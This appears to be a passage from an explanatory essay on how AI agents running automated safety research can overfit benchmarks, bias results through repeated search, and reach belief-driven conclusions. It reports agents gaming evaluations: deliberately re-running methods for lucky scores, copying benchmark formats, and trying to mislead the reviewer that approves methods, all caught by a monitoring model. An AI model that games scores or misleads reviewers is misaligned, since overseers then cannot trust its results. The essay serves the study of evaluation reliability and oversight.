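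Pass thresholds can also become less reliable with repeated use. When agents try hundreds of versions and keep the best one that passes, some versions near the threshold will pass by luck. In a week-long run on a 72-billion-parameter model, agents submitted 227 versions, and the winning version passed the check for needless refusals by 0.001 on a scale from 1 to 10.

### Can an agent overfit cases it never sees?

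An agent that can't see a benchmark's test examples can't memorise them, but it can still overfit through its scores, like the analyst with the coin-toss labels described earlier. This contradicts the claim by Chen and colleagues that an agent "never sees benchmark test examples, so it cannot overfit a benchmark".

The study contains evidence against the claim. The agents that tuned on one benchmark never saw its examples either, and their gains didn't carry over. They had the benchmark's name, its baseline score and a one-line hint about how to improve that score, which is enough to tailor a method to the benchmark's form.

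The researchers also acknowledge that their best result for each failure is the highest of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck biases it upwards, as it did for the best of the filter team's 20 versions. Suppose 150 equally good methods each have a true accuracy of 50% on four benchmarks of 200 questions. If their errors are independent, the highest average score would be about 5 points too high, or about 9% of the gap if the untrained model also starts at 50%. The real bias is probably smaller, because the methods are related and some are much better than others. In the sycophancy run, for example, 98% of the methods used the same basic approach. Luck matters little for deception, where the best method closed 82% of the gap, but it could be a noticeable part of the 26% for sycophancy.

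Another Claude model checked the records of all 1,601 methods and flagged 39 for cheating. In 26 of these, the agent had deliberately re-run the same method in the hope of a better score, which one agent called "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, the agent had built training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight, it had tried to mislead the reviewer that approves methods. Some agents did more than one of these. Only one flagged method, a lucky re-run, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result.

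The 26 re-runs broke a rule, but the permitted search also biases the result upward, because it keeps the highest of about 150 noisy scores. Removing every cheat would leave that bias in place. The monitor caught cheating in 2.4% of runs, but it may have missed some, so the true share could be higher.

*cua-speedrun* (2026), a paper on measuring the speed of agents that operate computers, has a more extreme example of overfitting by an agent. A coding agent had to choose the 32 of 107 computer tasks that would best predict a new model's score on all 107. It developed its method on results from six models, and after each attempt it received only the average error from predicting each model's score using the other five. Over 34 attempts, that error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, while the error on a seventh model, which the agent never had access to, rose from 3.90 to 4.00. The agent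 could also work with the six models' results directly, so this isn't a pure case of learning from scores, and six models make a very small validation set.

*AIRA_2* (2026) cites an earlier experiment with agents that enter machine-learning competitions. Choosing each agent's final entry by its test score instead of its validation score raised the share of entries that won medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. Part of that gain is luck, since picking the highest test score also favors entries that got lucky on the test. The rest came from better entries that the agents had produced but not selected.

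Overfitting isn't inevitable, though. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) starts from the same worry, that an agent which only queries a validation set can still tune to it, and asks why the gap stays small in ordinary machine-learning research. The title points to an answer: a method that fits into a short description has little room for the quirks of particular cases. A standard bound makes this precise. There are at most 2ᵇ methods that someone can describe in *b* bits, so with 95% confidence none of them scores higher than its true rate by more than

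√((*b* ln 2 + ln 20) / 2*n*)

on *n* independent cases. A description of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) takes about 340 bits. With 50,000 cases, the bound is about 5 points. With 200 cases it is 77 points, which is useless, and even a description of a single token leaves it at 19. Short methods may well overfit less in practice, but most safety benchmarks are too small for this argument to guarantee it.

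A good result on held-out examples may not show that a method works. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) describes agents that found shortcuts in a dataset, such as always giving the most common answer in a mathematics task. These shortcuts also worked on the held-out part of the data, because it had the same flaw. Chen and colleagues' hidden benchmarks are a better test than a random split because most of them came from a different source or used a different format.

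The ten results on the hidden benchmarks support the claim that when agents had to improve several different benchmarks at once, at least part of their gains carried over to new cases with the same cause. The broader claim that agents cannot overfit a benchmark is wrong as written.

### Why the comparison with people is uneven

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, and each researcher $150.

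But the people couldn't revise their ideas. Each had up to eight hours to write a proposal, which the study's authors then implemented and scored. There were about four human ideas per failure and about 150 scored methods from the agents, which saw each result before trying the next method. The study therefore compares untuned ideas with tuned ones, and its authors say they don't treat this as a direct comparison.

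The 6.4 hours suggest that the agents' first ideas were often no better than the best human one. For deception, the two winning ideas also differed mainly in the details. Both trained the model to give the same honest answer under pressure as without it. A fairer contest would let the researchers revise their methods using the same scores, then compare both sides' final methods on a test that neither side had used.

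### Agents who reach opposite conclusions

Agents can also search through ways of analysing a result. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, studied this in ordinary data analysis, not AI safety. They gave agents one of four questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, along with the same data and the same instruction to be rigorous. The prompts for each question differed only in a short paragraph stating a belief. On immigration, half the agents were given an anti-immigration view and half a pro-immigration view.

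Each agent tried 100 statistical models in ten rounds and chose one to report. There were 20 agents for each belief, and together the agents reported 160 analyses. An independent AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of them. Human experts rated 40 of the analyses, and a majority of them accepted 31, though the experts often disagreed with one another.

On immigration, the agents' conclusions differed according to their assigned beliefs, and the gap was 72% as large as the gap among 42 human research teams who had analysed the same data. A smaller gap remained when the researchers shuffled the immigration figures between countries and years, which removed any real relationship. An analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

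The records also show that agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results in the first round. Their results then diverged because each agent used its earlier results to decide what to try next. When two agents found a similar negative effect, the anti-immigration agent took it as a finding, while the pro-immigration agent attributed it to differences between countries and adjusted for them. The gap widened further when the agents made their final choice of which model to report.

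These are forking paths in Gelman and Loken's sense, except that the agents recorded every model they tried. Nobody had told them to look for a particular answer, and someone reading only one final report would usually have found nothing wrong. An agent that believes its filter works could likewise find a plausible reason to discount each case the filter misses.

### What an m-value would take

To judge a reported result against the alternatives, Miao and colleagues propose the m-value, short for "multiverse value". Unlike a p-value, it holds the data fixed and asks how often another reasonable analysis would give a result this extreme. For a reported result *t*, it is

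*m* = 2 × min{Pr(*T* ≤ *t*), Pr(*T* ≥ *t*)},

where *T* is the result of an analysis drawn at random from a stated collection of reasonable ones.

To estimate this for the immigration question, the researchers pooled 4,392 analyses by agents with positive, negative or neutral views, for about $100 in total. Of the human teams' results, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if they had been typical of this collection. Among the statistically significant results, the share was 40%.

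A good analysis can have a low m-value, because a team that understands the data unusually well might make a choice few others would think of. The value also depends on which analyses the agents produce. As *ForkSCOPE* points out, these agents varied their work along seven dimensions fixed in advance, so the collection could leave out important choices. In a related study it cites, about a third of the 1,120 choices recovered from agents' analyses didn't fit a fixed list of this kind.

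Miao and colleagues suggest that the idea could extend to evaluations of AI models, where the choice of benchmark or metric can change the conclusion. To compute an m-value for its claim that the filter blocks 95% of harmful requests, the filter team would need to:

1. Freeze the filter.
2. Have agents with different views of it design several hundred reasonable evaluations, each with its own requests, labels, judge and settings.
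3. Have independent reviewers reject the faulty designs before anyone sees a score.
4. Run the rest and count how many give a result of 95% or higher.

If 15 of 500 evaluations gave results at least as favourable as the team's, the one-sided m-value would be 0.03, and readers would know the team's result was unusually favourable. With 300 requests in each evaluation, the filter would judge 150,000 requests. Running most filters on that many requests would be affordable, but checking the labels would probably cost more.

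The requests have to vary along with the judge and settings. If every evaluation reused the original 60, the patched filter would score about 95% in most of them. The result would look typical, so the m-value would not show that the filter was narrow. Even with new requests, the evaluations would cover only the failure classes that the agents could think of.

The team also has to vary the evaluations rather than the methods. A search over 150 automated methods is meant to find the top scorer, so the winner's position at the extreme end of the 150 doesn't show whether its score is inflated.

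### Cheaper checks, harder reviews

Agents can make some safeguards easier to apply. Miao and colleagues point out that human researchers rarely record every analysis they try, whereas a program can log an agent's every attempt. Readers can then count the versions instead of trusting the team's memory. A team can also use file permissions to keep test cases away from an agent, which can be more reliable than a colleague's promise not to look. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study began each attempt with no memory except a file of notes. A team could erase what such agents had learned about the held-out requests by deleting that file and restarting from an older version of the method, which it couldn't do with a human engineer.

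AI agents also make it easier to produce fresh tests. An auditing model can generate hundreds of new conversations for each version. A team can also have agents repeat a whole project with different benchmarks to see what carries over, whereas few human teams could spare the effort to develop the same safety method four times.

But a log is only useful if somebody can interpret it. *ForkSCOPE* calls choices that appear in an analyst's code but not in the written report "silent decisions". To look for such choices, Chen and colleagues had a monitor compare each agent's paper with its code, since no person could have inspected 1,601 methods closely.

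Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automation could make safety research less reliable even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage it. They are most concerned about tasks that have no clear measure of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Deciding whether a good benchmark score means that a model is safe is one such task.

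Reviewers might miss more errors in AI agents' work than in people's. One reason is that developers train agents to produce work that people approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be ones people don't notice. Agents can also make mistakes that no human colleague would, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" where the model under test can read it. And they can produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry.

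People can also overestimate the strength of evidence by treating related results as independent. Suppose ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if a model is safe as if it isn't. For a reader who starts at 50%, ten independent results would raise the probability that the model is safe to 99.9%. If all ten rely on the same assumption, so that they are either all right or all wrong, the probability should rise only to 67%. Agents built on the same model are more likely than separate human teams to share such assumptions. When Chen and colleagues gave five agents five different human ideas to start from, the agents' methods were more varied at first, but the difference disappeared within about 20 attempts.

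Bowkis and colleagues offer an argument but do not measure how often this happens. They accept that human researchers also write for approval and share assumptions, and nobody has yet compared the error rates of humans and AI agents on the same hard safety questions.

Chen and colleagues reply that their own task is comparatively safe to automate because methods are judged on benchmarks chosen in advance. That does remove much of the judgement from checking each method, but somebody still has to choose the benchmarks. They found in their own experiments that this choice largely determined whether a method generalised, in ways that were hard to foresee. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to start designing the measures as well as improving them. A flaw in such a measure would affect every method that agents tune on it, and a complete log of the tuning wouldn't reveal it.
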